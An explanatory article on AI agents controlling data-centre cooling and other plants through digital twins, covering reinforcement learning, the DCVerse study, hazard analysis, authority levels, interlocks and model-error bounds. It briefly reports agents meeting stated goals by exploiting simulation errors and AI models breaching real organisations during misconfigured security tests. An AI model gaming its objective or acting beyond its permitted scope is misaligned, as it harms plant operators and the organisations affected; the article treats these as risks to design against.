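# AI agents in control loops with digital twins: security, privacy and misaligned goals

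## What digital twins and AI agents do in a control loop

A digital twin is a simulation of a specific physical system. Live measurements keep it up to date, and it can inform or drive the system's control. Engineers build twins of cooling systems, factory lines, power grids and radio networks, and call the physical system the plant. People also use the term "digital twin" for software imitations of people, which are a different subject. AI agents, which are software that chooses actions towards a goal, increasingly train inside twins, plan with them and act on the plant through them.

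A digital twin lets an agent make its mistakes in software instead of in a real data center, but it also creates new ways to fail. Someone who alters the plant's measurements can introduce errors into both the twin and the agent's decisions. A twin detailed enough to control a process may also reveal trade secrets about it or the habits of people nearby. And an agent can meet its stated goal without doing what its operators wanted, sometimes by relying on an error in the simulation.

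### Models, shadows and twins

One common classification is based on how data move between the plant and its simulation. With a digital model, people transfer data manually in both directions. For example, an engineer types in last month's readings, runs the simulation and decides what to do about the result. A digital shadow receives measurements automatically, but its output affects the plant only if someone acts on it. A digital twin, in the strict sense, exchanges data automatically in both directions, so a change in the simulation can change the plant.

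*Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, in which a digital twin differs from ordinary engineering models mainly because it is continuously updated to keep it in step with the plant, even though the observations are noisy and partial. By this definition, a simulation could still count as a twin if an operator carries out its advice by hand. The looser definition is more convenient for control work, since an operator can grant or withdraw automatic control in a minute without changing the simulation. Both definitions exclude a simulator that engineers fit once to old data and never update, although marketing material often calls that a digital twin too.

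### Loops, policies and agents

A control loop repeats the same cycle. Sensors measure the plant and send out a stream of readings, called telemetry. An estimation step turns those readings into a best guess at the plant's current condition. A controller decides what to change, and actuators such as valves, fans and pumps make the change. The sensors then measure the effect. A household thermostat runs this cycle with one reading and one switch.

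In a data centre, air handlers blow cool air past the servers, a chilled-water circuit carries the heat from the air handlers to the chillers, and a condenser circuit carries it to cooling towers outside. Simple controllers hold each piece of equipment at a setpoint, a target value such as a supply-air temperature, and an AI agent normally chooses the setpoints. Suppose the air reaching a rack has warmed from 24 °C to 26 °C. The agent could change the setpoints to supply colder air, more air or colder water. Each choice puts load on a different machine and takes a different amount of time to affect the rack's air temperature.

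Reinforcement learning finds a rule for such choices by trial and error. The state s is the condition of the plant at one moment, the action a is what the agent does, and the reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the step. The plant then moves to a new state s′ with probability M(s′ | s, a). A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

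J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues on cooling two commercial buildings. Each action was a twelve-dimensional list of setpoints and on-off switches, and the reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used over five minutes. With five-minute steps, an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 gives energy used an hour from now 89% of the weight of energy used now, and energy used a day from now about 6%. With a factor of 0.9, the weight after an hour is 28%. An agent trained with the lower factor would have almost no reason to cool a building in the morning ahead of a hot afternoon.

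A policy trained this way is a numerical function that maps readings to a fixed set of setpoints. To build a language-model agent, developers start from a general model trained on text, describe the goal and the plant in words, and connect tools that let the model query the sensor archive, run the twin or request a setpoint change. The model reads each result and picks its next call. Such an agent can take in a maintenance note or explain a proposal to an operator, which a numerical policy cannot do. But its reach depends on the tools connected to it, and the same request may produce different calls on different days. A reviewer can run a numerical policy on millions of simulated states and tabulate its outputs. It is harder to cover a language-model agent's inputs this way because they include free text, which has no well-defined range.

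### Four jobs for the twin

For either kind of agent, a twin can provide a training environment, estimate quantities that no sensor measures, make forecasts for planning, and check proposed actions. One twin may do all of these, and a flaw in it causes different damage in each role.

An agent usually trains on the twin before it controls the real plant. Bedogni and Chiariotti (2023), in *A Web of Things Architecture for Digital Twin Creation*, put a twin and a learning agent alongside the heating system of an occupied house. They note that even a modest neural-network agent often needs millions of steps to learn. At five minutes a step, one million steps on the real plant would take nine and a half years, and the agent would control the plant badly for much of that time. A twin can run as fast as the computer allows. Records from the old controller are a poor substitute because that controller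 avoided damaging actions, and an agent that has never encountered them may never learn a good policy. In their design, the agent therefore sends its commands to the twin during training, and the software later connects the same agent to the real sensors and actuators. In the house, the system sent the occupants advice on thermostat settings.

The weak point of training an agent in a digital twin is whatever the twin leaves out. Bedogni and Chiariotti expect a trained agent to avoid catastrophic actions on the real system because those actions were heavily penalized in simulation, but they say training succeeds only if the twin accurately represents the effects of actions. If the twin can't represent a frozen pipe, the agent receives no penalty for freezing one in simulation and starts controlling the house without having learned to avoid it.

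The estimator's job exists because few plants have a sensor everywhere that matters. A data hall might have a thermometer on one rack in ten (an invented ratio), leaving the twin to fill in the rest from airflow and server load. A standard method, the Kalman filter, alternates prediction and correction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The difference in brackets, between the sensor reading and the twin's prediction, is called the residual. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the reading, and lies between 0 and 1 for a single quantity measured directly. In a hypothetical example, the twin predicts 24 °C, the sensor reads 25 °C and K is 0.3, so the new estimate is 24.3 °C.

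When estimation fails, every later decision is based on false information. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor") describes a test of this kind by the Swedish research institute RISE. AI agents used tools to monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor drifted from the true value, none of the tested models identified the fault. The timber was damaged in the simulation, and no alarm went off. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, concluded that an agent can only be as good as the information its tools provide, and that how dangerous it is depends on the actions they allow. An independent estimate of moisture, calculated from temperature and drying time, would at least have produced a growing residual for someone to investigate. It would have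 helped little with K close to 1, because the estimate would then have followed the faulty sensor readings.

A forecast predicts what the plant will do under a given plan. In model predictive control, software tries many sequences of actions on a model over a fixed horizon, adds up the predicted rewards, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and starts again with fresh measurements. Schena and colleagues discuss this use of a model alongside its use as a practice environment for learning. In practice, the two uses differ in timing, because a forecast must be ready before the decision is due. Detailed airflow simulation is usually too slow, so planners work with simplified or learned models. Errors in one step of a forecast feed into the next, so the later steps of a plan may bear little relation to the real plant. The search also picks the sequence with the highest predicted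 reward, which favours sequences whose rewards the model overestimates.

The twin can be used to check a proposed action by simulating it before the plant receives it. Software then blocks or alters the action if the simulated result breaks a limit. This check is a form of action gate. If it is too lax, it passes dangerous actions, and if it is too strict, it rejects useful ones until operators lose patience and switch it off. A less visible failure can occur when the same twin is used both to train the agent and to check its actions. Suppose the twin omits a pocket of warm air that recirculates at the end of one row of racks. The agent learns from the twin that slower fans are safe, and the check then passes slower fans because it relies on the same flawed model. Only a separate model or a real measurement can expose the error.

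### DCVerse: a twin for data-centre cooling

DCVerse, a platform from researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Alibaba, combines several of these jobs for a data-centre cooling plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two connected loops. In the physical loop, sensors in the plant update the twin, and chosen actions go back to the equipment. In the cyber loop, the twin trains and tests a set of policies called the "policy reservoir".

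The twin combines physics with learned models. The physical part models the chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers from manufacturers' specifications and runs in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. To speed up calibration, the team systematically varied the main controls, recorded the simulated responses and trained a light statistical model to imitate them. They then fitted the twin to historical measurements. Its average error was then 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water, 1.86% for the power of the whole cooling plant and 2.89% for the power of the chilled-water pumps, the largest error among the six quantities.

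The reservoir holds policies from different learning algorithms and settings, each with notes on the conditions that suit it and its past performance. In each round of control in the published design, the software collects sensor data, updates the twin, draws candidate actions from the reservoir and simulates each one. If a candidate breaks a safety limit in simulation, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted action. The software then selects the best candidate. In an optional expert check, an operator reviews the simulated outcome and approves the action, modifies it or falls back on a conservative policy.

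Zhang and colleagues tested the policies only in a calibrated twin of a real data centre, although their abstract could suggest that they used the data centre itself. The baseline was a conventional rule-based strategy that follows industry standards. One learned strategy set the temperature and fan speed of the air handlers, and a second also set the temperature of the chilled water. The service limits for air entering the IT equipment were 18 °C to 27 °C and 30% to 60% relative humidity. The first strategy used about 3.08% less energy than the baseline and the second about 4.09% less, and neither broke a service limit during the evaluation.

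The simulation also shows where the savings came from. Both strategies ran the fans more slowly than the baseline. The joint strategy also chose colder chilled water, which made the chillers use more power but reduced the water flow, and so the pumping energy, by enough to leave a net saving. This explanation is physically plausible, and an operator can check it against experience. The size of the saving, 4.09%, is less certain because it is only about twice the twin's average error in total cooling-plant power. Some of that error would cancel if the twin misjudged the baseline and the learned strategies alike. It may not cancel, however, because the learned strategies used lower airflow and, in the joint case, colder water, and Zhang and colleagues note that records from rule-based control cover a narrow range of conditions.

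They also offer a theoretical reason to trust policies from a good twin, using a bound from earlier work on learning from recorded data. The bound applies to a cautious model that treats poorly known states as a dead end with a penalty. A policy's score in such a model can exceed its score on the plant by at most 2γRₘₐₓα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for error in the starting state. Rₘₐₓ is the largest absolute reward possible in one step, and α is the model's largest error in next-state probabilities across all states and actions. The bound shrinks to zero as the model becomes exact, which supports the case for constant updating, but it is very loose for a far-sighted agent. With γ at 0.99, the first term is 19,800 × Rₘₐₓ × α. Since no two scores can differ by more than 200 × Rₘₐₓ, the bound is uninformative once α passes about 1%. The calibration figures also can't be used as α, because they are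 averages and α is a worst case.

Zhang and colleagues report no experiment on the expert check, which is the human part of the design. They list validation across large, varied real data centres as future work.

### How far such loops have reached

Most research on learned control of data centres, like the DCVerse trial, stops at simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) sorts 28 control studies by validation method. Eighteen relied on simulation alone, and five were tested on physical hardware or in a production facility. A single coder classified the studies from abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but the imbalance is large. The paper also cites an earlier review in which reported energy savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, so any one percentage is hard to interpret without its baseline.

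*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, lists three planned steps towards real use: a small physical testbed, then shadow mode, in which the agent receives live data but its decisions are only logged, and then supervised control of non-critical equipment. The building experiments by Luo and colleagues did use real chillers, but they were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It is unclear whether Google's data-centre cooling, which many accounts present as the field's founding success, used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed without a public primary source showing that the controller was not a form of predictive control.

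Commercial language-model products mostly give advice. Emerson (2026) has announced an assistant that works with process-simulation software at a user's direction and can, for example, help engineers with models that fail to converge. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes five further agents for power and water plants, which monitor equipment and recommend actions. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes a joint project whose agents would do more than advise. They are meant to "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep the critical decisions. These announcements report no results. According to TechTarget, industrial agents currently do more coordination than control, and their use in production remains limited.

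The longest record of closed-loop control by a learned policy comes from ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where operators of a distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained a policy on a simulator built from plant data, and operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand. In early 2022 the policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It has since run in routine production for more than four years, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. The company says steam use is about 40% lower than under manual control.

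Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the ENEOS technology, reports a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents control the removal of acid gases. It gives initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and around 5% in power use, though detailed evaluation was still under way. The example closest to data-centre cooling is a chiller plant at the drug maker Merck's West Point site, where Phaidra, the vendor, claims about two years of results from AI control. All of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in it, and Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article. The ENEOS and Fadhili accounts do not mention live updating of the simulators, so these two leading examples may use digital models rather than twins in either sense.

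Data-centre operators remain wary of giving AI control of equipment. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 operators by Uptime Institute, an inspection and rating firm, only 14% would trust AI to change equipment configurations and one in three would trust it to control equipment, IEEE Spectrum reported. In the 2026 survey, the share who believe that AI improves efficiency fell from 58% to 52%, according to Techstrong IT. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) reports that 40% see fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 points in a year. Operators had most confidence in AI for predictive maintenance and analytics, and much less in letting it change equipment settings on its own.

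## Deciding what the agent may change

An operator might let an AI agent predict a pump failure but not let it slow the pump. Designers of a control loop have to decide early whether the agent will only provide information or also have authority to act, because that determines how much the rest of the design must guarantee. If the agent only recommends a fan speed, the loop needs a decent twin and an attentive operator. If the agent sets the speed itself overnight, the loop also needs limits, a fallback controller and protection that still works when the twin is wrong.

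A hazard analysis provides a basis for deciding what the agent may change. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits control loops because it covers inadequate control as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes brake pedals that broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Stronger pedals would not have corrected this flaw in the simulation's design.

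### From a diagram to a list of unsafe actions

The analyst first draws every path that carries data or commands, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. In the cooling loop, operators sit at the top, followed by the agent, the building-management system and the local controllers on the chillers, pumps and fans. Telemetry flows up to the twin, the agent and the operators' screens. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, programs and language-model agents as controllers. By that standard, the drawing should include a shift supervisor and a vendor who can update the agent remotely.

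An arrow means that a command or reading can travel that way, though it may arrive late or the receiver may ignore it. The drawing can still expose mistakes. It may show that two controllers can send conflicting speeds to one fan, or that the operator who is supposed to overrule the agent sees only temperatures that the twin has estimated.

Next comes a list of losses, meaning any outcome that the people with a stake in the plant find unacceptable. (Leveson and Thomas put this step before the drawing, but they expect analysts to revisit both.) For a data centre the list might include injury, damaged equipment, interrupted computing and wasted energy. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A failed sensor is a possible cause of a hazard and does not belong on this list. Using the service limits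 from the DCVerse study, the cooling loop has three obvious hazards:

- H1: air entering the servers is colder than 18 °C or warmer than 27 °C.
- H2: relative humidity is below 30% or above 60%.
- H3: a chiller, pump or fan runs outside its manufacturer's limits.

The last list covers control actions. An action is unsafe if, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, it leads to a hazard. This can happen when a controller fails to give an action, gives one that causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook cases within them. The table applies the categories to two actions in the cooling loop, with invented examples.

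| How the action goes wrong | Changing fan speed | Changing chilled-water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves the fans at night speed when server load doubles (H1) | The agent keeps a mild-weather setpoint as a heatwave arrives (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The agent slows the fans in a row where warm air recirculates (H1) | The agent asks for water so cold that the chiller nears freezing (H3) |
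| Mistimed | The agent slows the fans before colder water has reached the air handlers (H1) | The agent asks for colder water only after the racks are hot (H1) |
| Too long or too briefly | The agent slows the fans for a short test and never restores them (H1) | The agent ends the extra cooling when one sensor recovers and the rest of the hall is still hot (H1) |

The mistimed fan command is especially important because the better of the two DCVerse strategies combines slower fans with colder water. Both changes may be safe once the plant has settled, but a rack can overheat if the fans slow before the water cools. Reversing the entry gives the requirement that the agent must not slow the fans until the water at the air handlers has reached its new temperature.

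The analyst then asks why the agent might break that requirement. In STPA, every controller bases its commands on a process model, its picture of the system, and much of this agent's picture comes from the twin. The cause might be a stuck water-temperature sensor, a twin that models colder water as arriving instantly, or a chiller that never responded to the agent's correct request for colder water.

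Timing and duration could be especially hard to manage because AI and human controllers may work at different speeds, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A setpoint also stays in force until something changes it, so if the agent slows the fans and then crashes, the fans stay slow. One remedy is to let each change expire after, say, 15 minutes unless the agent renews it. The plant should then return to a setpoint that would be safe on the hottest day, which may not be the previous one.

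Leveson and Thomas advise keeping an entry even when an alarm or interlock already covers it, because in the worst case the safeguard fails or does not suit the situation. Nobody would deliberately design an agent to send dangerous commands and rely on something else to stop them.

Learned policies make the list harder to complete, since an engineer cannot tell from a neural network's weights when it will slow a fan. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing a task into phases and testing the policy in each one under increasing disturbance. In calm air, a simulated delivery drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs, but it sometimes came closer than the required 0.25 m, a hazard that the success rate did not reflect. Success fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s, and the paper proposed 4.5 m/s as the operating limit.

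That limit is less certain than it looks. If the 4.5 m/s test also had 20 runs, 95% means one failure, and the true failure rate could still be nearly one in four. Senczyszyn and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis assumes an accurate simulation and may not find every failure. For a cooling agent, the same tests could vary outdoor temperature and server load instead of wind to show where its authority should end.

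### Grades of authority

An agent's authority, meaning what its outputs can reach, is different from its autonomy. A highly autonomous language model may have no access to the plant, while a fixed numerical policy may drive a valve. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, rank systems by autonomy from level 0, which gives fixed outputs, to level 4, which plans, acts and learns continuously. They warn that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy rises. Their scale describes only the software, so an operator has to set the agent's authority separately and can enforce it with permissions and wiring.

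With read-only authority, the agent can receive telemetry and query the twin, but it cannot send anything to the plant. This level is sensible for any agent with an unknown error rate, and it is enough for summarizing alarms or spotting a worn bearing. The remaining risk is that staff who trust the agent may stop checking for themselves. The agents that missed the drifting moisture sensor in the Swedish kiln test would have missed it with read-only access too.

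An agent with advisory authority proposes changes that a person carries out. The person may know something that no sensor records, for example that a technician is working inside an air handler. Advice can also be very useful. The best-known early claim in this field, a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy, came from a neural network's recommendations, though critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The weakness of advice is the operator's workload. An agent that makes a proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day, and an operator who has accepted the first 200 is unlikely to check the next one carefully.

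Letting the agent change setpoints within limits removes that burden and leaves the fast work to simple controllers, which keep holding the last requested temperature if the agent stops responding. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a production data centre, so this grade can save substantial money. The limits should be enforced outside the agent. In one study reviewed by Ullah and colleagues, correcting a policy's actions after it had chosen them reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to the reward. Limits on single setpoints are not enough, because the slowest permitted fan speed and the warmest permitted water may each be acceptable alone but could overheat the hall together.

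In direct actuation, the agent positions valves, runs fans or switches machines with no simpler controller in between. This can achieve savings that simpler controllers miss, and it has worked in the ENEOS column, a slow process that keeps its conventional protections. But a slow or crashed agent leaves equipment in whatever position it last commanded, which is a risk where a process can go wrong in seconds. Direct actuation can also be hard to distinguish from setpoint control. The agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues sets both temperature setpoints and fan speeds, and the fan speeds are closer to direct commands.

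These grades work best when the operator assigns them to individual actions. A cooling agent might change supply-air temperature within two degrees, only advise on chilled water, and have no access to the switches that start and stop chillers. The operator should also decide in advance what lowers a grade. TechTarget suggests buyers ask what happens if the agent has stale or incomplete data, and a good answer would be that it falls back to advising.

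The operator should also revisit the decision when the agent's language model changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, the operator must strengthen them or restrict the model. A plant could violate this constraint by accepting an update to the language model, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

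### Why interlocks must stand apart

A safety interlock stops or limits equipment at a fixed threshold. One might shut down a chiller before its water freezes, and another might run the fans at full speed when the air at a rack gets too hot. Each needs its own sensor, simple logic and connection to the equipment, and the agent must not be able to change the threshold.

One reason to keep an interlock independent of the agent is that a shared fault can defeat both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent alone would overheat a rack once a year and that an independent interlock fails to respond one time in a thousand. A rack would then overheat about once in a thousand years. If the interlock instead reads the same sensor as the agent, and faults in that sensor cause 5% of the agent's mistakes, the interlock cannot respond in those cases and a rack overheats about once every 20 years.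 Making the interlock ten times more reliable would hardly improve that figure.

An interlock that relied on the twin would have the same weakness, because any error in the twin that misled the agent would mislead the interlock too. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry association, recommends using the twin as a "single source of truth" that checks agents' queries against current constraints. This is convenient for everyday operating limits, because someone can change a limit once and have it apply to every agent. But a single wrong edit could also loosen a limit for every agent, so the last line of protection should not read its thresholds from the twin.

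An interlock that protects equipment may not protect the service that depends on it. For example, freeze protection saves the chiller by switching it off, which takes cooling away from the servers. The agent's limits therefore need to stop well short of the interlock's threshold, and a trip should count as a failure of the loop even if no equipment is damaged.

### When a command meant for the twin reaches the plant

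Giving the twin and the plant the same interface lets an agent trained on one run on the other without changes. In the rollout planned for *LC-Opt*, the policy trains in simulation and eventually sends commands to hardware controllers over BACnet or Modbus, two common protocols for building and industrial equipment. With a shared interface, a simulated command and a real one may differ only by an address in a configuration file.

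An engineer might want to see what happens in the twin when the fans drop to 30% speed, but a leftover setting could send the command to the live building-management system instead. A good twin makes this mistake harder to notice because its readings closely resemble the plant's. An action gate would help only partly, since it might block 30%, but 60% could be within the limits and still be wrong for that hour. The opposite mistake is less obvious. The agent's commands go to the twin, where the simulated temperatures fall as expected, but nothing changes in the overheating hall.

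Skilled testers can be mistaken about where a test environment ends. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those models were working on hacking tasks, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a plant command would reach the wrong system.

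The most dependable way to keep test commands from reaching the plant is to give test sessions no plant credentials and no network route to it. Each command can also include its target and an expiry time, so that the plant's gateway can refuse commands that are meant for the twin, have no target or have expired. Before a test, an engineer can raise the twin's supply-air setpoint by half a degree and check on a plant instrument that the real setpoint has not moved. An intruder could also misdirect commands deliberately, so the agent must not be able to change the credentials or the target and expiry time on a command.

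### The government principles and the industry manifesto

Two recent documents offer guidance on these decisions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties.

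The agencies ask operators to consider first whether a simpler, established technology would meet their needs. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every AI-enabled process needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for switching. They should test first on dedicated infrastructure and move to production only after sufficient results outside it, which also reduces the chance of sending a test command to the plant. Where possible, the plant should push data out to the AI system so the system needs no permanent connection into the control network.

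CISA and its partners give their firmest warning about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also observe that predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while language models typically work in business systems, perhaps on exported data. A language-model agent that changes cooling setpoints would depart from that pattern. The guidance does not prohibit such an agent, and it gives no numerical test for when human approval can safely be dropped.

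van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026), in *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto*, go into more detail. Their ten "laws" for the Digital Twin Consortium forbid any direct path from agent to actuator. An agent may request an action, but a separate layer must check it and give the same verdict whenever the plant is in the same state. Permissions rise from read-only through advice to action in "green" zones and then "yellow" ones. Humans can override every agent, optimizing agents cannot alter safety constraints, and nothing that an agent learns may enter production without formal approval.

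Van Schalkwyk, the manifesto's lead author, also chaired the working group, and his company, XMPro, sells software for industrial agents. The press release on EIN Presswire, *Digital Twin Consortium Publishes Industrial AI Agent Manifesto, Led by XMPro*, lists XMPro's marketing lead as its contact. A disclaimer in the manifesto attributes its opinions to the authors alone. XMPro's involvement is a reason to look closely at thresholds that a vendor can advertise, though it does not make the requirements wrong, and BP and several security suppliers contributed to the government principles too. The manifesto's site acceptance test requires at least 15 days of continuous autonomous operation, and XMPro's *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* page displays "15+ days" of autonomous operation in its banner. A 15-day test in March would reveal little about how a cooling agent behaves in August.

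Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley also overstate what their design can do when they call safety "structurally guaranteed". A checking layer can guarantee that every command is checked, but not that the check is correct. Some of their requirements conflict. They rule out direct protocol interfaces between agents and equipment, but then list direct protocol implementation in the agent's software as an accepted form of integration. One passage lets the agent act in yellow zones as long as it notifies a human, while another calls for a human in the loop. They give "safety authority agents" ultimate override capability at the highest permission level, but elsewhere they leave sub-second emergencies to conventional safety systems, which is much closer to the government advice.

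van Schalkwyk and Whiteley also set different approvals for different changes. An increase in autonomy needs the operations, safety and plant managers, but a new model version needs only an AI engineer and the operations manager. If a new version is much more capable, it could outgrow its safeguards without the safety manager ever seeing the change. An operator using the manifesto as a template should send both kinds of change through the stricter approval.

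## Checking that the twin still matches the plant

An operator who lets an agent change setpoints within limits has probably tested those limits in the twin first. If the twin no longer matches the plant, the limits may be wrong, and the agent will keep following them. The mismatch can arise without an intruder, although someone who falsifies readings can cause many of the same errors.

### How twins go wrong without an attack

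Some errors are built into the twin from the start. To run quickly, a building simulator may treat the air in a hall as evenly mixed, so it can't reproduce a warm pocket at the end of a row of servers, whatever its settings. More measurements don't fix this kind of error. Fitting the twin to them may just distort a setting, such as the servers' heat output, until the average temperature comes out right.

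Other errors develop later. Scale builds up inside condenser tubes, filters clog and fan belts slip, so a twin calibrated when the cooling system was new gradually overestimates how much heat the system can remove. Staff may also move servers to another row without telling whoever maintains the twin. *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection* (Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2022) gives two general reasons why a twin stops matching its plant: the plant's behaviour changes, and the plant can send the twin only limited data.

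Late data can make a twin inaccurate even when the plant has not changed. Suppose a fan fails and a rack warms by 0.5 °C a minute (an invented rate). A reading that arrives four minutes late makes the rack look 2 °C cooler than it is. If delays are uneven, the twin may combine current water temperatures with old air temperatures and calculate a heat balance from readings taken at different times. The fitting software may then change a setting to account for the discrepancy. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp from the instrument that took it.

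A twin may also record the agent's own actions incorrectly. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) found that control software on a 5G test network could report a command as successful although the base station had never applied it. A cooling twin would have the same error if it recorded the fan speed the agent requested without checking the speed the fan reached.

Faulty sensors are especially hard to spot in a control loop because the controller can hide the fault. Suppose the supply-air setpoint is 20 °C and the sensor drifts until it reads 2 °C too low. The controller lets the air warm until the display shows 20 °C, when the real temperature is 22 °C. The racks then run warmer and the chillers use less power than the twin predicts, so a useful check has to compare readings from different instruments.

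### How small errors compound

A 1% error in each prediction sounds harmless, but the damage it can do depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A standard result called the simulation lemma compares a policy's score in the twin with the same policy's score on the plant. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the twin calculates them correctly, the two scores differ by at most

γεR/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest total-variation error in any single step. Total variation is the share of probability that the twin assigns to the wrong next states. If the plant moves to state A with probability 0.60 and to state B with probability 0.40, and the twin predicts 0.61 and 0.39, the error is 0.01.

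The formula adds up the effect of the twin's errors at each step. In one step, the twin misplaces at most ε of the probability, and the misplaced part can change the future score by at most R/(1 − γ), the score for earning the largest reward at every step. Discounted by one step, this contributes at most γεR/(1 − γ). Summing the contributions over all steps, again with discounting, divides this by another 1 − γ.

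With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.9 of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 99 of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. At five minutes a step, the first agent looks ahead about 50 minutes and the second more than eight hours. The 1% error costs the first agent at most a tenth of the possible score. For the second agent, the bound offers almost no assurance that a good score in the twin means a good score on the plant. (The bound for DCVerse has the same form but is twice as large, because it allows negative rewards.)

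Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula overstates the danger for far-sighted agents. It counts another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps the total reaches 100%, and then it keeps rising, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the twin and the plant still have in common. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, or about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. Their bound, again with correct rewards, is

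R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This bound gives 0.83 when γ is 0.9, only a little lower than before, and about 50 when γ is 0.99, half the earlier figure. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so no bound that uses only these quantities can be lower. The case resembles a cooling pump that runs forever in the twin and earns a reward of 1 at each step. On the plant, the pump has a 1% chance at each step of failing permanently, after which the reward is 0. With γ at 0.99, the policy scores 100 in the twin and about 50 on the plant.

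An agent that uses the twin to choose its policy can fall short of the best policy by twice the bound, because the twin may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. In the example with γ at 0.99, the shortfall can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100.

Real losses can be far smaller, partly because ε is the largest error in any state, and a policy may rarely visit the states where the twin is worst. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the twin, although its formula has an extra factor of 2. If the twin is exact except in one region where its error is 10%, and the policy spends 1% of its time there, the average error is 0.1%. An operator can't work out this average from the old controller's records alone, because a new policy will visit different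 states.

Some errors also don't affect the reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the correct score. Similarly, a cooling twin could be wrong about an empty corridor's temperature without affecting any decision. Most plants also have low-level controllers that correct small disturbances, whereas the pump in the worst case never recovers.

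Total variation can make a small physical error look large. If the plant moves to exactly 24.0 °C and the twin predicts 24.1 °C with certainty, the two distributions don't overlap, so the error is 1, the same as if the twin had predicted 40 °C. For continuous quantities such as temperature, Dann and colleagues often prefer measures that account for how far apart the predictions are. *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) likewise replaces the probability error with a distance between the twin's states and the real network's states that reflects differences in both rewards and transitions. The loss from moving a policy to the real network is then at most a weighted sum of that distance and the policy's shortfall within the twin.

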